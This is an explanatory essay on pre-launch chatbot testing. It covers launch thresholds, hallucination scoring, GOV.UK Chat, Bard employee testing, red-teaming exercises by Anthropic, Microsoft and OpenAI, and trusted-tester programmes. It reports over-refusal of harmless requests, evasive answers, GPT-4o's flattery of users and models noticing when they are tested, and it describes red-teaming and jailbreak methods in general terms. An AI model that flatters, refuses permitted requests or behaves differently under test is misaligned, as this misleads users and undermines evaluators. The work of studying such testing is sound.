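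The previous version of the chatbot is an easier benchmark. Every change to GOV.UK Chat was meant to improve at least one of six criteria without compromising the others, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The criteria list groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness separately, so a change that makes answers safer by leaving things out should show up as a loss. However, comparing each release only with the last can let quality drift downward. If the test can't detect a loss smaller than one point, five releases in a row could each lose almost a point and pass, leaving the product nearly five points worse. A fixed minimum prevents this, and a first release needs one anyway because it has no predecessor.

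Comparing a chatbot with its competitors helps to show whether users would gain by switching. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. But competitors can perform very poorly. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on research in which major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, so a new chatbot could do ten percentage points better and still fail in 47%.

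A team can also set the threshold according to how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does p times as much harm as a right answer does good, the share of right answers has to be above p / (1 + p), which is the break-even rule for SimpleQA's penalties. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time passes if an error is less than 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. That accuracy seems fine for film recommendations. For drug doses, an error might easily do 200 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the threshold would be about 99.5%.

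Harm seems the best basis for the minimum, since the other three comparisons don't establish whether people can safely act on the answers. Estimating p is difficult, however. Kalai and colleagues think an ideal penalty for errors might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A team that builds a chatbot for one purpose has an easier job, though it will still be guessing to some extent.

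### How an average hides a bad subject

The subjects in which errors do the most harm may make up a small share of a public chatbot's traffic. Suppose a test has 1,900 factual replies about everyday subjects, of which 97% are supported, and 100 about medicine, of which only 60% are supported. The overall score is 95.2%, which is above the bar, even though four in ten medical answers are unsupported.

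The average also gives the team little reason to fix the problem. Halving the medical failures would prevent 20 bad answers and raise the score by one point, the same gain as fixing 20 answers about football.

The remedy is to set a separate bar for each high-risk subject and add enough prompts on that subject to make the result meaningful. In this example, 100 medical replies give a margin of error of almost ten points either way. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,000 replies, far more than a random sample of this size would contain. Separate bars can also cause false alarms. If a chatbot is good enough in 20 subjects and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, it will fail at least one about 64% of the time. It makes sense to reserve separate bars for the few subjects where a bad answer could do serious damage, and to retest on new prompts after a narrow failure.

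A product's purpose can also change which failures matter. Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA play two roles. When it played Mount Everest and taught people about itself, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. When it played a music recommender, about 9% of its replies failed to recommend any music and about 7% gave a broken link. A reply that recommends nothing may make no factual claim, so a groundedness bar could miss it.

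### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A chatbot can make fewer errors by declining to answer. A developer's incentive to train it to do so depends on how tests score those replies. Kalai and colleagues prove that under all-or-nothing grading, declining to answer never has the highest expected score, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

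Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will change much, because a model that always guesses would lose points on one such test but gain them on the nine benchmarks. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the rule in each question. Under this rule, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, although they list the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.

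This is the same trade-off as the break-even rule for harm, except that the tester picks the confidence level and works out the penalty from it. The new part is telling the model the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty in the question makes the same policy best at every level, which is to answer when confidence is above t and otherwise decline. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by asking the same questions at several values of t. If a model is told to answer only above 90% confidence and is right just 80% of the time when it answers, it is overconfident, and a launch bar could include a limit on that gap.

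*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks. It also traces the bias of automatic raters to the people whose judgments train them, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If this is right, better benchmark scoring would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme has limits. It sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it penalizes a wrong middle initial as heavily as a dangerous instruction. It also doesn't deal well with a question the user meant differently, such as one about phones from someone thinking of landlines. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

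I would add that the proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how hard developers actually tune their models to these ten tests.

 That depends on decisions inside the companies, which the mathematics can't settle.

Rewarding abstention too generously causes the opposite problem. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models of the time, by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". A launch bar that limits errors therefore also needs a minimum answer rate. A chatbot can also give only the part of the answer it can support, or ask what the user meant, instead of answering fully or declining.

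### Hallucination as a reason to stop a launch

Until May 2025, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. That month, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it promised to treat hallucination as a concern that could block a launch. It didn't specify a measure, set of prompts or threshold, so a hallucination rate in a later system card wouldn't show whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Better evidence would be a limit published before the test, or a release that OpenAI held back because of factual errors.

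There is a reasonable case for leaving room for judgment, since no numerical bar then in use covered what OpenAI's expert testers had noticed about that update. But judgment works better as an additional reason to stop a launch than as a substitute for a numerical bar, because a test can't block a launch if the same people can use their judgment to excuse a failure.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot comes closer to a public example of a release held back over accuracy. It searches the guidance on GOV.UK for relevant passages and uses a language model to write an answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included red-teaming by colleagues from across government. About a dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth phase, and the team invited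 1,000 to the fifth.

Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the GOV.UK chatbot's responses useful. But experts who checked a sample of answers found a few hallucinations, and the team concluded that the chatbot was not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team kept working on the chatbot instead of opening it to everyone.

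Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Satisfaction barely changed, from just under 65% of users in the first experiment to 64% in the later app survey. In the app survey, 73% found the chatbot useful. That survey had only 45 responses, so it could easily have missed a real change. Still, a team relying on user ratings would have had little sign of either the original accuracy problem or the improvement.

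The test behind the 90% figure is strict, because assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. If the figure comes from the 1,338 in-scope questions that the team reviewed in the app pilot, its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% covers only those answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got one that fell short, and 12 got none.

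The team also favoured accuracy over other qualities. It accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds, although users in tests were more satisfied with faster answers. It preferred a partial answer or no answer to a misleading one, and added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests. According to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, the chatbot has no translation feature because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

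The Government Digital Service's accounts, however, give no pass mark for the chatbot as a whole. They report that accuracy reached 90% and that the team felt confident enough to open access, but not whether 88% would have stopped the launch. All app users got access on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and the official launch came on 14 May. By then the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions, performing as well as it had in the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

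Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, then tried some tax questions. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. According to LBC, the chatbot told him the scheme had no upper income limit, but parents lose all eligibility at £100,000. His examples don't disprove the 90% figure, since he chose the questions himself and an average across all topics can hide a weakness in tax. Even if the figure is exactly right, about 1,000 of every 10,000 answers will fall short, and users can't tell from the wording which ones.

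## Internal evaluation, employee testing and red-teaming

Neidle found the childcare error because he asked about a subject he knew well. Before a launch, a company can look for errors like this by running the chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, asking employees to use it, or having people attack it.

### Building a fixed test set

An offline evaluation starts with a list of things the chatbot should and shouldn't do. Engineers gather prompts for each item, run a candidate version on all of them and grade the replies. They keep the prompts and grading rules the same for the next candidate, so that any change in the score comes from the chatbot or from chance.

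Grading replies is the hard part of testing a chatbot. For chatbots that follow a script, for example to book an appointment, a tool called Botium compares each reply with a file of expected replies. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, argue that such tools mostly test one request and one reply at a time and handle any variation in wording poorly, though they have yet to run the experiments meant to confirm this. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so a person or another model has to judge what it means.

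A safety test also needs prompts that are likely to draw harmful replies. In 2023, Google Research described how the company had moved from writing these prompts by hand to keeping a shared library that language models help extend. Google measures how much the prompts vary in length, style and cultural setting, and checks that they include both openly hostile questions and innocent ones that might draw a harmful reply.

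At first, people graded all the replies. This was slow, and the grades were inconsistent because Google had no standard definitions of safety. The company then wrote guidelines for its raters and had language models do some of the grading, while people handled complex or ambiguous cases. Raters can still disagree, and Google's researchers found patterns in how raters from different backgrounds disagreed about safety. A majority vote can therefore hide a problem that one group of users would notice.

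### LaMDA's safety test

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote safety rules for LaMDA, then paid crowdworkers to hold 8,000 conversations with a version of the model. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 turns, for about 48,000 turns in all. Some conversations were natural chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and some were adversarial, with the crowdworkers trying to make the model break the rules.

Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply broke each rule, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reply counted as safe only if at least two of its three raters answered "no" for every rule. The team used these ratings to train LaMDA to predict whether a reply was safe, and the finished system discarded drafts whose predicted safety score was too low.

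For the test, the team held back 1,166 of the adversarial conversations, which contained 1,458 turns. Each version of the model received these conversations and wrote the next reply, and three raters judged each reply by the same rule. Using only adversarial conversations makes the test efficient. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe in ordinary chat, 1,458 ordinary turns would produce only one or two unsafe replies, too few to compare versions.

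The score doesn't estimate how LaMDA behaves when nobody is provoking it. The test conversations also came from the same exercise as the training data, so a good score shows only that the model resists the kinds of provocation those crowdworkers thought of, in English. Because the crowdworkers wrote their messages to an earlier version, they couldn't adapt to a new version's replies, as a real attacker would after a refusal.

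LaMDA's quality test used 1,477 conversations of at most three turns, so it could not have shown whether the model became repetitive or contradicted itself after twenty turns.

Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix gaps in what a test covers, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in April 2025. A team that reuses the same prompts can gradually fit the chatbot to them. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

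### Google's company-wide test of Bard

Employees can ask questions that no engineer put in the test set. On 15 February 2023, nine days after announcing Bard, Pichai asked all Google staff to spend two to four hours that week testing it, according to Business Insider, which saw his memo. He wanted them to "pressure test Bard", according to the memo as quoted by CMSWire. Testers sent feedback on the quality, safety and groundedness of Bard's answers, the three areas in which he had promised a high bar.

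About 80,000 employees had tested Bard by the time it opened to the public on 21 March, according to Pichai (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). That was just under half of the workforce, which BGR's *Google CEO Wants Bard Tests Of Up To 4 Hours From Employees* put at more than 170,000. If each tester spent the two to four hours Pichai asked for, the testing took 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total.

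According to 9to5Google, Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, also asked staff to rewrite Bard's wrong answers on topics they understood well, and offered them a badge for their internal profiles for doing so. Goodwin lists some of the rules in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Rewritten answers had to be polite and casual, with an "unopinionated, neutral tone", and could not describe Bard as a person or suggest that it had emotions. Staff were to give a thumbs down to answers that were hateful or gave legal, medical or financial advice, and not rewrite them.

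A rewritten answer is more useful to engineers than a complaint because they can train the model on it. But training on the corrections changes the model, so someone has to test it again. The rule about medical and financial advice was sensible, since few Google employees are qualified to give such advice. However, it also meant that Google got the least detailed feedback on some of the subjects where errors do the most harm.

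Google also could not calculate an error rate from this work, because staff chose their own questions and probably reported surprising answers more often than dull ones. An engineer may notice a subtle mistake about software that most users would miss, and can describe it so that a colleague can reproduce it, but is no better than anyone else at spotting a mistake about kidney disease.

Some Google employees asked Bard about the company's layoffs of about 12,000 people, which had recently begun, according to Maxwell and Langley (2023) in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*. One employee described to Bard an IT company that had laid off 12,000 people, and whose chief executive then cheerfully asked the remaining staff to spend time playing with a chatbot. Bard called the request inappropriate. Employees chose which conversations to share, so these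 examples don't show how common such questions were. Other employees reportedly warned Google against launching Bard at all.

The bigger difference between employees and the public is probably in how they use the answers. Employees know that the product is unfinished and that colleagues may read what they type. Few would ask a prototype at work about a suicidal thought or a rash on their child, and fewer would act on the reply without checking it. Employee testing therefore shows little about what happens when someone trusts the chatbot.

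Even a test this large can miss rare faults. If each of the 80,000 employees asked 30 questions, they would see 2.4 million answers. A fault that occurs once in a million answers would come up two or three times, and someone who saw it would have to recognise and report it.

On Bard's first day in public, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked which side it took in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Bard replied that it sided with the government and hoped the court would break up Google's "monopoly", Prakash reported. A Google spokesperson said that Bard shouldn't endorse a particular viewpoint on subjective topics, which is close to the guidelines staff had a month earlier. Employees may have found and reported this behaviour before the launch, but if so, Google hadn't managed to fix it.

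### How a red team works

In October 2022, after about a year of internal testing of LaMDA, Google reported that product experts who deliberately attacked the model had found harmful outputs that ordinary internal use had not revealed, many of them subtle. LaMDA stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. It also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages that contained certain terms, because it couldn't distinguish them from hostile messages.

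Red-teaming begins with deciding what to look for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that OpenAI staff usually set the first priorities by asking who could be harmed, how, and by whom. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misinformation and bias. Red teams can also look for groundedness problems. In medicine and law, the questions OpenAI suggests include whether the model has become overconfident or invents more citations.

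The company then recruits people who could find those problems. Outside experts have knowledge that its staff lack and less reason to want the launch to go ahead. However, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the model early may give these experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

No stage of development is ideal for testers to attack a model. Testing it before safety training reveals what it can do, but its replies are often less helpful at that stage and the finished product will behave differently. Testing a nearly finished version is more realistic but leaves less time for changes. Only the released product has exactly the safeguards that users will encounter, but the public is already using it by then.

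During the attack, testers record the exact conversation, the type of problem, how serious it seems and why they think so. Staff then compare each example with the company's policies, which may not cover it. For instance, people testing GPT-4o's speech for OpenAI found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice.

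Red-teaming feeds back into offline evaluation when developers turn its discoveries into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce more prompts like those red-teamers had written. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each bad request before it reached the image generator. The company can easily rerun such a test on later versions, but the test covers only the problems people have already found.

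Fixes can create new problems, so one round of red-teaming is rarely enough. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models over several rounds, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The company's red team identifies the risks, and its product teams are responsible for fixing them.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

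*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early exercise. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to make an AI assistant behave badly. Conversations were supposed to last four turns. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

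The red-teamers attacked four kinds of model without knowing which one they were using. The first was a plain language model, shown one example conversation so that it would act as an assistant. The second was shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third wrote 16 replies each time, and a separate scoring model selected the two least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

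This trained kind of model became harder to attack as it got larger, but the other three kinds showed no such trend. The system that chose from 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. A company that looked only at harmlessness, or only at groundedness, could easily prefer a chatbot that avoids the question.

The examples of good behaviour made no significant difference. This surprised the researchers because the same technique had reduced toxic replies in an earlier offline test. They suggest that the fixed prompts in that test may have been less adversarial than people who could hold a conversation. If so, the offline result held for those prompts but was a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

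The crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. That average depends heavily on which models they attacked, and nearly half the attempts (17,739) were against the largest model with the 14 examples, because Anthropic wanted training data from it. Other people who reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed about what counted as a success. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

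The attacks were also less varied than their large number suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, and some of these workers reused a template with a few words changed, which was a quick way to earn more. None of the attacks tried to get the models to produce malicious code, although the training data had included code. Anthropic's own staff found a successful type of role-play attack that was missing from the collection.

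### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's models misbehaved in 35% of ordinary conversations. Apart from the crowdworkers' intentions, the test gave them extra chances. Suppose every reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Someone who asks one question has a 5% chance of getting a harmful reply. A tester who sees two replies on each of four turns has a much higher chance of getting at least one:

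1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Real testers also choose prompts that they expect to work, and change their approach when the model refuses. To estimate failures among the public, a company would have to know how often people behave like this:

failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × b

Suppose users attack the chatbot in one conversation in 10,000 (a = 0.0001), 35% of those attacks succeed (s = 0.35), and the chatbot fails in 0.1% of all other conversations (b = 0.001). A million conversations would then include 35 successful attacks and about 1,000 failures that nobody tried to cause. Halving the attackers' success rate would prevent 17 or 18 failures, while halving the ordinary failure rate would prevent about 500.

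At best, a red team measures s. A successful attack can still matter more than ordinary failures if it does far more damage, for example by helping someone make a weapon. But a company that wants to reduce everyday mistakes needs a sample of everyday conversations.

Success rates from separate exercises are hard to compare, because a rise from 10% to 15% could mean that the chatbot got worse or that the testers got better. Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random, which makes comparisons between the models fairer, although the rates still don't apply to the public.

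### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's team had done more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that many of the most effective attacks combined weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one video-processing application, an outdated software component could have let an attacker reach internal systems, a flaw that testing the AI model alone would have missed. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

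The team also plays ordinary users who trigger harmful replies by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to such a person is probably worse than the same reply to an attacker, yet most safety research assumes hostile intent. In one operation, testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies, since testers can't always tell which ones would make a vulnerable person feel worse.

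In another operation, the team checked an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled them by hand. Fifty images give at least a rough estimate of how often the generator shows each gender for that prompt, but not for other prompts.

After finding one harmful reply, a team may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again, why the prompt worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. Ordinary security flaws are generally easier to reproduce and to rank by severity.

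Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work ever to be finished. They cite theoretical and experimental research suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. A launch bar that requires every possible attack to fail would therefore be unrealistic. They recommend making attacks take more effort than they are worth. A company could base its bar on how many hours skilled testers need to succeed, and require more hours for the most dangerous kinds of output.

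### Automated red-teaming

Microsoft now has too many AI products to test entirely by hand, so its red team uses PyRIT, a free tool it developed. A tester gives PyRIT a goal, such as getting the chatbot to produce hate speech. PyRIT can generate many variations on a prompt, send them to the chatbot, have another model score the replies, and run attacks that take several turns. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works, which testers can't learn from a single success.

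This approach was common in research by early 2024. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and related methods. Of these, 42 combined trial and error with AI, usually by having models write test prompts or look for errors in replies.

Automation makes attacks easy to produce, so judging the replies becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attacks, of which 50 succeed. An automatic scorer that catches 80% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies would report 40 real successes and 199 false ones. Without a human check, the success rate would appear to be 2.4% instead of 0.5%. A person checking the flagged replies would have to read only 239 instead of 10,000, but would still miss the 10 successes that the scorer didn't flag.

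Errors like these are more likely in specialised subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical or biological weapons. The team has had to call in experts for some of these. Scorers can also miss problems that their training data doesn't cover. Feffer and colleagues point out that some automated red-teaming used classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive chatbot replies, which contain only certain kinds of offence.

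Language also limits testing. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that their safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in their post-training. But all four languages are widely used, and the team says less common ones need more research. Translated English prompts are also not enough when what counts as harmful depends on local politics or culture.

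### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues think the term "red-teaming" covers too many practices to be reassuring by itself. They examined six publicly reported exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Two reportedly involved six or seven months of red-teaming, while crowdworkers elsewhere had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers were given a specific risk to investigate, while others were told little more than to find harmful behaviour. Only half the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong.

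These differences affect the results. Testers who are short of time tend to keep trying whatever works quickly, which can leave harder kinds of attack untested. Feffer and colleagues also found that 69 of the 104 papers covered only risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only risks they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. They worry that the focus on disputed risks draws attention away from clearer dangers and makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests. One study they cite found that a model wouldn't explain how to buy a can of Coke.

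Feffer and colleagues' best-known criticism is that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to cancel the release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may never recommend cancelling because of conflicts of interest, and that external teams don't have the power to force it.

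That no release was cancelled is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers found their cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and a company has little reason to publish a red-team report on a model it never releases. A company can also sensibly fix a problem instead of cancelling the release. But Feffer and colleagues found that the public reports often gave too little detail to tell whether the fixes had worked.

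They see some value in red-teaming. In every case, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. To improve it, they propose a list of questions for every exercise, such as which version the team tested, how much risk would be acceptable, and who has to fix the problems.

Red-teaming practitioners accept part of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer's paper in conceding that red-teaming is no panacea. They present it as one source of evidence alongside benchmarks and outside assessments, and say that different products need different testers and kinds of access. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider some scepticism healthy. They argue that benchmarks measure known harms, whereas red-teaming can discover new ones, which is hard if every exercise follows the same script. They published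 their own way of describing attacks to help companies compare findings, but warn that such frameworks are often too restrictive.

This is a good defence of variety, but it doesn't show that a particular product is safe enough to release. Of the five case studies in Microsoft's paper, only the one about the video application describes a repair. Ahmad and colleagues list details that a company might disclose, such as the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced its decisions, but they leave the choice to the company. They agree with their critics that someone has to be accountable for the risks a red team finds, and they say the thresholds should come from outside the company.

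## Trusted-tester programmes and what they can catch

Employees and red-teamers do not use a chatbot quite as customers will, so companies invite trusted testers from outside, partly in the hope that they will behave more like ordinary users.

### How a programme works

A company first chooses its testers. For its June 2026 preview of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI approached selected organisations itself and offered no application form or waiting list, according to *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* instead invited safety researchers to apply. A company can also let anyone register and admit people in batches. These methods attract different testers. People who sign up to try an unreleased chatbot probably like new technology more than most, and may forgive its faults more readily.

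Testers then accept terms, which can include a confidentiality clause. The clause gives the company time to fix a fault before competitors or reporters hear about it, but it also lets the company decide whether the public ever finds out. Terms can also restrict the testing. When Google let outsiders try LaMDA in 2022, it said its policies prohibited them from knowingly generating hateful, sexually explicit, violent or illegal content. A tester who tried to provoke such content, as a red-teamer would, was therefore breaking the rules.

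A company can let testers use the chatbot as they like or give them set tasks. Free use shows the company what people want from the product. Set tasks make the results easier to compare but, like a fixed test set, miss problems they weren't designed to cover.

The design of the feedback form affects what testers report. Google's testers could rate each LaMDA reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. People are more likely to tap a label than to write an explanation, because it is quicker. But "untrue" could cover both a wrong date and dangerous medical advice, and no label fitted a refusal to answer a harmless question, a problem Google already knew LaMDA had.

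Engineers also need a record of what happened. OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 testers who reported technical faults for the exact error message, the time and the request ID. Google did not link its LaMDA ratings to people's Google accounts. That protected their privacy and may have made them more candid, but it probably made it harder to ask follow-up questions or to tell whether ten poor ratings came from ten people or one.

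Finally, staff have to triage the reports, which means merging duplicates, ranking the rest by severity and trying to reproduce the faults. If 10,000 testers each send one report a week for six weeks, and each report takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 3,000 hours. Reproducing a chatbot's faults can be difficult because the same prompt can produce different replies. If a prompt produces a bad reply once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report.

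OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a process for handling newly discovered jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Under this process, staff reproduce each jailbreak, assess it, decide how urgent it is and fix it, then add it to the company's regular evaluations.

### AI Test Kitchen, Bard and OpenAI's "alpha" phase

Quartz reported that AI Test Kitchen, Google's app for trying LaMDA, was at first meant for selected academics, researchers and policymakers. By August 2022, anyone could register, and Google began by admitting small groups of US Android users, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* (2022). Feedback from Google employees had already reduced the number of inaccurate or offensive replies, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational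 skills* (2022).

The app offered three demos instead of an open chat window. In "Imagine It", a user named a place, such as the ocean floor, and LaMDA described it and suggested where to go next. In "List It", LaMDA broke a goal such as planting a vegetable garden into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" allowed free conversation about dogs, and LaMDA was supposed to return to dogs if the user changed the subject.

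Such narrow demos make ratings easier to interpret, because a rating of "off topic" is clear when the only topic is dogs. But nobody could use the app to find out how LaMDA would answer a question about chest pain or income tax.

Bard's programme was much broader. It covered a general chatbot and lasted about six weeks in early 2023. According to Prakash, Pichai told staff in a memo that Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers "from a variety of backgrounds and perspectives". The parts of the memo that Prakash quotes don't explain how Google chose these people or what they had to sign. The figure is for invitations, so the number who used Bard regularly may have been smaller.

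Google already had about 80,000 employees testing Bard, eight times the number of outside testers. The outside testers were still useful if they asked about things that Google's staff did not.

In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users could, "in some cases", give direct feedback before a launch. Alpha testers could have described the flattery, which the update's A/B test did not reveal despite its favourable results.

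Testers might not have caught ChatGPT's flattery, because people may enjoy being flattered and those who volunteer to test the chatbot probably like it already. OpenAI would have done better to ask them a pointed question, such as whether the chatbot had ever told them they were wrong.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any account of running this phase with ordinary users. Its help page for the GPT-5.6 preview mentions organisations that previously had "alpha access", which suggests that business customers sometimes test models early. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reports that some models labelled "Alpha" appeared in ChatGPT, apparently by accident, and soon vanished. Neither is good evidence that OpenAI did what it had proposed. It may have done so without announcing it, and because it proposed the phase only "in some cases", it wasn't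 committed to it for any particular launch.

### How rare a failure can testers find?

Suppose a chatbot fails in a certain way in a fraction p of conversations, and testers hold N conversations. Each conversation escapes the failure with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all N escape it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the failure occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

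Pichai did not say how many conversations Bard's testers held. If 10,000 testers hold 20 each, N is 200,000. The middle column of the table gives the chance that a failure occurs at least once during such a programme.

| How often the failure occurs | Occurs at least once | Reported at least once, if testers report 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 10% |
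| 1 in a million | 18% | 1% |

A failure helps the engineers only if the tester recognises and reports it. The last column assumes this happens one time in 20, so p in the formula becomes p/20. That rate is made up, and the real one will vary from failure to failure, but the effect is large. At that rate, the testers are about as good at finding a given failure as 500 testers who report everything.

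One report may not be enough either, since a busy triage team could easily take it for a misunderstanding. If testers report every case of the failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the programme should produce two reports on average. The chance that the team investigates is then 32% if it waits for a third report, compared with 86% if it acts on the first.

The same formula gives the rule of three, the source of the margin given earlier for the attacks on GOV.UK Chat. If testers never see a certain failure, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)^N = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/N, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. So the limit is

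p ≈ 3/N

If a failure does not appear in 200,000 test conversations, it could still occur in up to one conversation in about 67,000. At that rate, a public chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would produce it 150 times a day. If testers report only one case in 20, then 200,000 conversations without a report are equivalent to only 10,000 without the failure, and the upper limit rises to 3,000 cases a day.

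### Why similar testers count for less

The formula assumes that each conversation is an independent sample of the conversations the public will have, but one person's twenty conversations tend to be about the same things. In the extreme case, a failure depends entirely on the user, for example on an unusual phone setting, and appears in all 20 of that person's conversations or in none. N then falls from 200,000 conversations to 10,000 people, and a failure that affects one user in 100,000 has a 10% chance of appearing, even if testers report everything.

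Testers can also miss failures because they resemble one another. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of its Welsh conversations, and one public conversation in 1,000 is in Welsh, so the failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. If the testers match the public and hold 200,000 conversations, about 200 will be in Welsh, and the testers will have an 87% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the company recruited mostly in California and only 20 of the conversations are in Welsh, the chance is 18%.

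Doubling the programme with the same mix of people would raise that to 33%. Inviting 20 Welsh speakers would raise it to more than 98%. A company with money for more testing should therefore usually spend it on testers unlike those it already has. A headcount such as Bard's 10,000 is also hard to judge without knowing who the testers were.

### Testers compared with internal evaluation

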